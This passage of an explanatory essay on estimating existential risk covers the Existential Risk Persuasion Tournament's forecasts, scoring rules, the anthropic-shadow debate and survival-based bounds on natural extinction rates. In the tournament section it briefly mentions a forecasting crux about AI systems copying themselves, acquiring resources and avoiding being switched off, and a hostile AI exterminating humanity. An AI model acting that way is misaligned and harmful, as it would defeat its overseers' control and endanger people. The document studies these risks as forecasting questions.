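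In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between quality and ease but argued that the field could easily improve on both. Stating one's assumptions, for instance, takes very little effort. Baum's point about measures without drawbacks is sound but applies to few real decisions, because most measures cost money that could go towards a different risk. A funder then needs at least a rough comparison.

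### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments grew out of doubts about experts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), people often cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts' predictions often cannot beat random guessing. But Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, and they were not competing in public. From 2011 the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting competition, which Tetlock's team used to identify "superforecasters", people with outstanding tournament records on short-run questions.

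Organisers commonly score such forecasts with the Brier score. They square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster whose credence is q and who states p expects a score of:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the probability she states, p, equals the probability she believes, q. This incentive to be honest fails for extinction, because nobody can collect a prize if it happens. She can be scored only if she survives, and her score is then p², which is lowest when p is zero. A forecaster who cared only about the prize would therefore put the risk at zero whatever she believed.

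Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers can't be checked. Organisers reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the first experiment, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. Researchers could test accuracy only on questions that had answers, though. If all the forecasters share a mistake about extinction, they earn rewards for repeating it.

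The Forecasting Research Institute used the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams, where they could revise their forecasts again. The organisers applied reciprocal scoring to forecasts for dates after 2030 and paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

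"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. The institute reported the overall medians in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gave those for AI in a separate post:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
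| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts and superforecasters differed most about AI in percentage points, but the experts' estimate of extinction risk was between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Both patterns suggest that part of the disagreement is about how fragile humanity is, and not only about what AI will be able to do.

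Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of argument hardly moved either side, despite rewards for persuasion. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

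Some participants had more mundane explanations. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and were tired. They argued through written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### A closer look at the disagreement about AI

The institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1 percent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end. They still converged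 very little, which makes tiredness and poor communication less convincing explanations for the tournament's result.

The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. Participants' own estimates implied that the best crux would close, on average, only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only about a 1 percent chance. To be consistent, they would lower their estimate only to about 0.09 percent if there were no such finding. These figures depend on participants predicting their own reactions, and people may change their minds more readily when something surprising actually happens.

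The groups agreed more than expected about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. These outcomes included both extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those for 2100. Even so, many of the sceptics' doubts seem to be about how soon AI will become dangerous. Karger attributed the disagreement to different long-run expectations and to basic differences in worldview, such as how well people expect institutions to respond to danger.

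### What the first answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of its 172 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three others, about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

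Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have come closer on AI partly because they expected faster technological change in general.

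Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

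### Why short-run accuracy is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the events to which she gives a 10 percent chance actually happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and thousands for one-in-a-thousand events. With human extinction, survival is the only outcome that anyone could record. If someone today gave equal credence to the experts' 6 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent, humanity's survival to 2100 should raise their credence in the lower figure only from 50 to about 51 percent. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

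Skill at short-run questions may not transfer to long-run ones. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' accuracy fell significantly when they looked more than 12 months ahead. The success of the no-change rule also suggests that someone who habitually bets against dramatic events will do well on most short-run questions, and we cannot tell from that record whether they would recognise the rare case in which the habit fails. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so it gives little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether artificial general intelligence exists by then, to which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

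Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In the institute's survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", produced estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Readers of the institute's announcement debated whether the format or the examples shown with it caused the difference. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, guessed that the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

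Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Few people make a career of studying human extinction unless they already think it a serious possibility. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51 percent against 19 percent), which may have left an even less typical group. The organisers acknowledged that the experts were not a representative sample of their fields.

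Experts on a danger may be more worried than other people because they were already worried when they chose to study it. That would not show that they are wrong, and studying the danger may instead be what convinced them that it is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned, which fits both explanations. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign people at random to study the subject and see whether their estimates changed.

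### What each side infers from the gap

People who trust the experts more can argue that the experts know how a disaster could happen, and that the superforecasters' caution led them to underestimate AI progress. But disagreement about the pace of progress explains only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times higher, so much of the dispute must be about what such systems would do and how people would respond.

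Those who trust the superforecasters more suspect that the experts' estimates reflect who chose to enter the field. They also argue that extinction would be hard to bring about, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them all. Those who side with the experts reply that a hostile system might have many possible methods and would need only one to succeed.

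Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' answers, seems to favour the superforecasters, because participants who scored best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts with the best scores, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.24 percent. However, five is a very small group, and superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight.

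A third response is to use both sets of numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, without assuming that it is right, and works with each group's forecasts. The gap between the groups may matter less than it seems for some decisions. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But the question of how much to spend in total depends much more on whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 6 percent.

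## Whether our own survival hides past catastrophes

A woman who fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes learns almost nothing about how many smaller fish live there, because they slip through. Geologists may be in a similar position with disasters in the anthropic shadow, meaning those that would have prevented our existence. Everyone in the debate accepts that we could not have discovered such events, but they disagree about whether this makes the existing record misleading. If it does, natural hazards could be far more dangerous than humanity's long survival suggests.

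### The 2010 model

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and two Oxford researchers gave the shadow its name. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start with a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, in a given stretch of the past. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humans survive it if it does. There will be people afterwards if the catastrophe doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − P, or if it happens and they survive, which has probability PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it happened, given that people exist, is:

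P(catastrophe given existence) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like ours, the catastrophe would strike 500, and 50 of those would still have people afterwards. The 500 planets it missed would also have people, making 550 in total. Only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, would have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and they take it to mean that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate".

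The ratio equals (1 − P + PQ) / Q, so it grows as catastrophes become deadlier. With P still at 0.5, the ratio is 50.5 if one planet in 100 survives and 500.5 if one in 1,000 does. As Q approaches zero, the ratio increases without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues use this conclusion against Hut and Rees's 1983 version of the cosmic-ray argument that particle colliders are safe. Hut and Rees were concerned with vacuum collapse, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody survives a vacuum collapse, so Q is zero and observers would find that Earth had stayed intact however common such collapses were. They find the same error in the safety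 review of the Large Hadron Collider.

They also look for signs of the shadow in the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters, by plotting each crater's size against its age. If large recent impacts tend to prevent observers from existing, the part of the diagram for large, young craters should be empty. It largely is, and the one clear outlier is the Chicxulub crater, from 65 million years ago. However, the same gap would appear without any selection effect. If impacts of a given large size happen once in 100 million years on average, there is only about a 1 percent chance that the last million years include one, whereas the last 500 million years probably include several. Geologists also know the ages of many craters only roughly. The diagram is therefore compatible with the shadow but provides very little evidence for it.

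Ćirković and colleagues expect frequency estimates to be too low for hazards that meet three conditions. The hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain enough, and scientists estimate it largely from records on Earth. Supervolcanoes are perhaps their best example. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. A collision with a black hole fails the third condition, because astronomers can estimate its probability from what they know about our part of the Milky Way. Asteroids are an intermediate case. The Moon preserves craters better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot yet date large numbers of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Telescope surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger from asteroids,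 which limits any bias.

### Thomas's rebuttal

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He reasons that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

He makes the point by changing the fishing story so that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and the woman knows this. The six-inch holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. In the original story she learns nothing because the size of the holes has no connection with the fish in the pond.

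Thomas describes a similar pair of cases about diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them died of a heart attack before 100, but this is no evidence for the diet. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, it would be very good evidence. He ends up with ten living centenarians either way, but in the first case he guaranteed this by choosing people who had already reached 100, whereas in the second it depended on their health.

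To find out which of these cases our own history resembles, Thomas sets up a model close to the one from 2010. There is one Earthling in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life on Earth has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, the Earthling of a late generation, knows Q but not P. He counts the eruptions in the geological record, all of which life survived. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to the frequency he observes, just as he would be about a coin's chance of heads after many flips.

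Jack differs from an ordinary coin-flipper in several ways, and Thomas argues that none of them matters. He begins with Jacob, who flips a coin to measure its bias while his dog watches. Each time the dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she never does. Heads represents an eruption, and a bark represents an eruption that ends life on Earth. Jacob can ignore the dog's silence because he has counted the heads. Once he knows that number, the coin's bias makes no further difference to how likely she was to stay quiet. If he had not seen the flips, her silence would be some evidence about the bias, because it suggests that there were few heads.

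Thomas then introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She lives at the same time as Jack and studies the same record of eruptions on Earth. Unlike Jack, she would still have existed if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, and she could have discovered that it had. If the shadow distorts Jack's estimate, Jill's estimate should differ from his.

But Jack and Jill can share nearly all their evidence. Both can know how eruptions work, how many there have been, that life on Earth has survived, and that there is an Earthling called Jack and a Martian called Jill. The only relevant difference that must remain is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given everything else they know, each could only be Jack or Jill, and Thomas thinks the two were equally likely whatever the rate of eruptions. Learning which of them he is therefore gives Jack no evidence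 about eruptions, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency, he should too.

One might reply that Jack, unlike Jill, knew in advance that there had been no fatal eruption, because he exists. Thomas answers that Jack had to learn he was a late Earthling, and that before he knew anything about who he was, he could have been Jill.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose Jack looks back over 1,100 generations and finds 100 eruptions, and Q is 0.1. For any possible value p of the chance of an eruption, the likelihood of this record is proportional to:

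p¹⁰⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰

The first factor covers the 100 generations with an eruption and the second covers the 1,000 without one. The third is the probability that life survived all 100 eruptions. It is tiny, but it is the same for every p, so it cancels out when Jack compares values of p. The product of the first two factors is largest when p is 100/1,100, or 1/11, so Jack's best estimate is the frequency he observed. He should not multiply it by 5.5, because the resulting chance of 1 in 2 would make his record less probable by a factor of more than 10¹⁸⁵.

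The 2010 paper already contains the mathematics for this result. Ćirković and colleagues model a series of possible disasters as well as a single catastrophe. In their formula for the series, the probability of surviving the disasters that happened is a separate factor that doesn't involve the disaster rate. They infer that the rates among surviving worlds will be strongly biased. But if an observer applies the formula to her own world's record, the best estimate of the rate is the frequency she observed.

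The figure of 5.5 would be correct if Jack knew the chance of an eruption and wanted to predict the frequency. If he knew that the chance was 1 in 2 and that life had survived, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 generations, because life tends to survive in histories with few eruptions. But Jack knows only the frequency. He shouldn't infer a chance of 1 in 2 from a frequency of 1 in 11, because a chance that high would have made it extremely unlikely that life would survive long enough for him to observe any frequency at all.

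A shorter record makes this easier to see. Suppose Jack looks back over only 11 generations and finds one eruption, which life survived:

| | If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 | If it is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that life survives all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Probability of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Probability of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Among the histories that life survives, a single eruption is about four times as probable with a 1 in 2 chance of eruption as with a 1 in 11 chance. But the first row shows that survival is about 280 times as probable with the 1 in 11 chance. Overall, Jack's evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. With 1,100 generations and 100 eruptions, both effects are much stronger, and the survival effect is still the larger.

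Thomas calls the original inference a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging a hypothesis by new evidence while ignoring how probable it was beforehand. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is positive for 99 percent of people who have it and 1 percent of people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of having the disease, because it is so rare. Jack's count of eruptions is like the positive test. If he already knows that life survived, the count should raise his estimate of the danger, but survival had already made a high rate very improbable.

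The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal, the case in which Ćirković and colleagues would have no confidence in the record. Jack knows there have been no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. Thomas compares this with seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. Zero is probably too low an estimate of the chance of heads, since no chance can be below zero, but this has nothing to do with observers. A coin with even a 1 percent chance of heads would produce such a run only about once in 23,000 attempts.

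Thomas applies the same criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 correction to the collider argument and to a later estimate of how long our species is likely to last. If he is right, Hut and Rees were entitled to use the Earth's survival as evidence. But that would not answer Kent's objection that their bound on the risk was too weak for an experiment that put everyone in danger.

### The premise about chances

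Thomas's argument depends on the premise that if Jacob knows the coin has a chance p of landing heads, his credence in heads before each flip should be p. This seems obvious for a coin, but it is less obvious for Jill, because eruptions affect how many people will ever live.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100, and Jacob is one of them either way. At first he knows all this but has no self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. Suppose he gives each result a credence of one half and then learns that he is Jacob. The probability of learning this was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so his credence in the small world rises to about 91 percent, although the coin was fair. He can match his credence to the known chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not at both stages, unless his existence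 was already evidence for the larger world.

Thomas chooses to match credences to chances in ordinary situations, after people have learned who they are. He is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in the bizarre situation where someone has no idea who or when they are. People measure a coin's bias without first asking how the flips will affect the future population, and he thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chance had to wait for an answer to that question.

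A critic could instead object to the earlier stage and deny that existence is evidence for a larger population. Learning who one is would then favour worlds with fewer people, and therefore a higher rate of fatal eruptions. This reasoning leads to the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. But it gives the shadow little support. If Jack and Jill count themselves among the same group of observers, the adjustment applies equally to both, so it cannot be due to Jack's inability to find a fatal eruption in his past.

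A different critic could say that our existence is not evidence of anything, because we could not have observed its absence, and that we should therefore take it for granted before considering any other facts. Jack would then have to ignore the first row of the table and use only the second, and the correction of 5.5 would be right after all. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, discusses this view as a standard objection to its own argument. The paper accepts that we should not be surprised to find ourselves in a world with life, but argues that this explains why nobody observes a lifeless world without explaining why any life exists.

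An example from an online discussion before Thomas's paper shows more clearly the harm in refusing to treat survival as evidence. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives and must play a second round. If his survival is no evidence about which gun he holds, he has no reason to keep it. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 percent for one who plans to switch. A participant who had at first defended the view that survival is no evidence conceded that it seemed incoherent to take existence for granted when estimating a risk but not when acting on the estimate.

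Someone could also defend the shadow by supposing that the universe contains a great many inhabited planets. Some planets will then have observers as late in their history as Jack, whatever the rate of eruptions. If Jack's *reference class*, the set of observers among whom he counts himself as a random member, contains only these late observers, it is no longer surprising that his planet has survived so long. Its survival is then no longer evidence for a low rate, and the full correction applies again.

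This rescue requires a very particular reference class. If Jack also counts observers who live earlier in their planets' histories, a high rate again makes it less likely that he would live so late. It is also unclear what "as late" means on another planet, since one could measure from the formation of the planet, the origin of life or the first use of language. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a paper about life elsewhere in the universe, treats the choice of reference class as a problem for many attempts to formalise this kind of reasoning. Because the correction appears or disappears depending on that choice, it is a poor basis for changing an estimate of volcanic risk.

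### Arguments in online forums

Participants in online forums had reached Thomas's conclusion before him, by similar arguments. Instead of the silent dog, one of them imagined a planet where a catastrophe never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. Planets with blue skies will have had fewer catastrophes on average than the true rate would suggest. Their inhabitants should still estimate the rate by counting catastrophes, because the colour of the sky adds no information once they have the count. Extinction differs only in that nobody is left to see the green sky, and the participant found no convincing reason why this should change the estimate.

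Another contributor supposed that the Cold War had carried either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of human extinction, with both equally likely beforehand. The probability of survival was then 1 percent on the first hypothesis and 90 percent on the second, so people alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. In a simple model with one inhabited planet, this holds under both of the leading rules for reasoning about one's existence. The self-sampling assumption is that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class, and the self-indication assumption is that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

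The agreement is not perfect in every model. A commenter calculated a case with two planets in which survival lowered the credence in the more dangerous of two hypotheses from 50 percent to 39 percent under the self-sampling assumption, and to 36 percent under the self-indication assumption. Another commenter thought that the small difference came from the Doomsday argument and should not be called anthropic shadow.

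Rose (2024), in a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, introduced Thomas's paper to effective altruists. One reader responded that Jack and Jill should act differently even if they have the same evidence. In his example, Jack repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and dies if it is red. He must eventually either draw again or accept a fixed 10 percent risk of death. If he is still alive, he has seen only non-red balls, so he will always think the jar is safe and draw again, however dangerous it is. Jill, who watches practice draws that cannot hurt her, would notice a dangerous jar.

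The reader later simulated the game and withdrew the objection. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 1 percent red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 50 percent. After ten draws, about 904 of the first group are alive and about one of the second. Drawing again is a terrible choice for that one player, but almost all the survivors have 1 percent jars. A survivor who doesn't know which jar he has therefore faces a risk of about 1 percent if he draws again, much lower than the fixed 10 percent.

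Thomas's article appears to have remained a working paper, and nobody seems to have published a formal reply by October 2026. Burock's preprint *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) makes the related criticism that the logic of selection effects applies to any set of things that might or might not have been selected, and has no special connection with observers. This fits Thomas's use of a dog and a coin, though Burock goes further and regards much anthropic reasoning as ad hoc. The anthropic shadow still has supporters, such as akarlin, whose essay *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) used the concept to discuss world politics. A commenter complained that reasonable people would believe in "literal magic" once somebody had renamed it.

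### What remains of the shadow

Thomas's result assumes that Jack starts out uncertain about the rate of eruptions. Suppose instead that geologists had shown, from the physics of magma, that the chance in each generation was 1 in 2. A record with eruptions in only 1 in 11 generations would not refute this, because that is what they should expect to find on a planet where life had survived. They should then predict far more eruptions in future than in the past. But they would need the evidence from physics to justify that prediction, because the mere possibility of a higher rate is no reason to raise an estimate based on the record.

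The original fishing story is also a good guide to a different question, how dangerous planets are in general. If some planets suffer many catastrophes and others few, observers will mostly evolve on the quiet ones. We therefore can't infer from the Earth's history that a typical planet is equally safe, because the typical planet may have no observers. This selection effect doesn't change the estimate for the Earth.

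In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts that the anthropic shadow probably would not shorten the Earth's habitable future enough to matter soon. He gives a deliberately far-fetched example in which a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has a 50 percent chance of exploding and sterilising the surface in any 100 million years. The chance that life would have lasted 4.5 billion years is then about 1 in 35 trillion, but we could still expect to have tens of millions of years left. Even if the risk were 50 percent in every 10 million years, civilisation would have plenty of time to settle other planets.

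Turchin worries that a planet that has survived by luck may be so fragile that a small disturbance could cause a catastrophe. The danger he describes arises when something builds up slowly towards an unknown threshold and humans push it closer in an unprecedented way. His main example is the climate. He fears that warming could pass an unknown tipping point and continue until Earth's average temperature reached about 65°C, and he wants urgent research on ways to cool the planet in an emergency. Asteroids do not fit his description, because people have no meaningful way to make large impacts more frequent.

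Turchin considered a similar objection before Thomas did. If the reactor had a 50 percent chance of exploding in any 200 million years instead of 100 million, about six million times as many planets would still have life after 4.5 billion years. An observer should therefore expect to be in the safer kind of universe. Turchin replies that every habitable planet may face some minimum level of danger, in which case no universe would be much safer.

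This reply works only if there is independent evidence for such a minimum. Turchin cites some, including Tyrrell's 2020 computer simulations of many Earth-like planets, in which chance played a significant part in keeping the climate habitable. How much weight the simulations deserve depends on how realistic they are. Without the simulations, the Earth's long survival counts against the idea that it has remained close to disaster.

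Turchin also criticises a 2013 study by Ramirez and colleagues for ignoring survival bias. They argued that temperatures about 100 million years ago, though much higher than today's, cannot have been high enough to start a runaway process, because life flourished then. On Thomas's analysis the inference is sound, since a Martian who watched the Earth stay habitable through that period would draw the same conclusion. The inference is weaker if the process depends partly on chance, because a planet might survive a dangerous period once but not the next time.

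Part of Turchin's warning doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. The Earth's past shows how the climate responded to natural changes. A rise in carbon dioxide much faster than in any of those changes is a different kind of disturbance, and Jill would have no record of it either.

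## What a record of survival can and cannot rule out

If survival counts as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues, its strength depends mainly on how long the record is. Humans have always lived with asteroids and volcanoes, but they have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years and with some newer technologies for only a few.

### 200,000 years of natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to put an upper bound on its risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. This bound covers hazards that nobody has discovered, which a sum of the probabilities of known hazards would leave out. An undiscovered hazard could have killed our ancestors just as a known one could, so their survival is evidence about both.

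The calculation assumes that the extinction rate, μ, stays the same from year to year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The probability that a species survives for at least t years is then:

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

If the risk of human extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. At 1 in 100 million a year, it would be 99.8 percent. Humanity's record of survival therefore very strongly favours the lower rate.

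To find a bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took 1 in 100 million as a baseline and asked which rates would make the record ten times less probable than that. Setting e^(−μt) equal to 0.1 gives μ = ln 10 / t, where ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.3. With t = 200,000, the answer is 1 in 87,000 a year. Rates above 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, make the record more than a million times less probable. The figure of 200,000 years comes from Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans, and an earlier starting point gives a tighter bound:

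| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate disfavoured ten to one | Yearly rate disfavoured a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

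These figures are upper limits, and the actual rate may be far lower. As Thomas notes, prior beliefs also matter. If someone had thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 ten times as probable as the baseline, the record would only bring her to even odds between the two. Prior beliefs matter much less when the ratio is a million to one.

The longer records need more care. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* points out that every living animal has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to early microbes, although almost all lineages have died out. A biologist who treated that line as one species' record of survival would get an absurdly low extinction rate. With so many lineages, some were likely to last, and this method counts only those that did. The genus *Homo* contained far fewer species, so the distortion should be smaller, but *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both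 died out during its two million years. The survival of the genus is therefore better evidence about disasters that would have killed every human species at once than about how easily a single species disappears.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against the extinction records of other species, whose disappearance would not have prevented anyone from studying fossils. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Other estimates are several times lower. The typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures fit the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival. They support the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, less strongly because the highest mammal estimate is above it.

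They also compared the bounds with the frequency of large disasters. According to one recent estimate, volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material about once in 17,000 years. If every such eruption killed everyone, the extinction rate would be well above 1 in 87,000 a year. But even Toba, the most severe eruption of the past two million years, may not have come close to killing everyone. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no population crash at the time. The much larger outpourings of lava that scientists link to mass extinctions happen once every 20 to 30 million years.

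### How long it takes to become an observer

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered a worry related to the anthropic shadow. People had to develop language, writing and science before they could find out how old our species is. If that development always takes a very long time, any species that can study its own record will find that it has survived for a long time, however dangerous its world is.

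To correct for this, they let T be the total lifespan of our species and S the time it takes to become capable of such observations. They then calculated the probability of a 200,000-year record given that the species lasts long enough to produce observers:

Adjusted likelihood = P(T > 200,000 given T > S)

They tried four models of how observers arise:

- A single chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, is equally likely in every year.
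- A single chance event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow.
- Several chance events have to happen one after another.
- Observers appear after a fixed time, with no element of chance.

The bounds change little if observers arise through a single event that is equally likely in every year. Even if observers normally take billions of years to appear, the million-to-one bound shifts only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the ten-to-one bound from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, while observers typically take a million years to arise. The rare species that do produce observers will do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any species last much longer. Their observers would typically find a short record, so a record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.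 The bounds also hold if the chance rises gently over time or if observers require only a few events. With two events, the typical record in this example is about 2,000 years.

In the fixed-time model, observers cannot appear early. If they take exactly 200,000 years to appear, every species that produces them has survived at least that long. For a fixed time τ, a survival record of length t and an extinction rate μ, the adjusted likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). When τ equals t, the likelihood is 1 for every extinction rate, so the record no longer puts a bound on the rate. A model with very many steps, or one in which the chance of observers appearing rises very steeply over time, gives nearly the same result.

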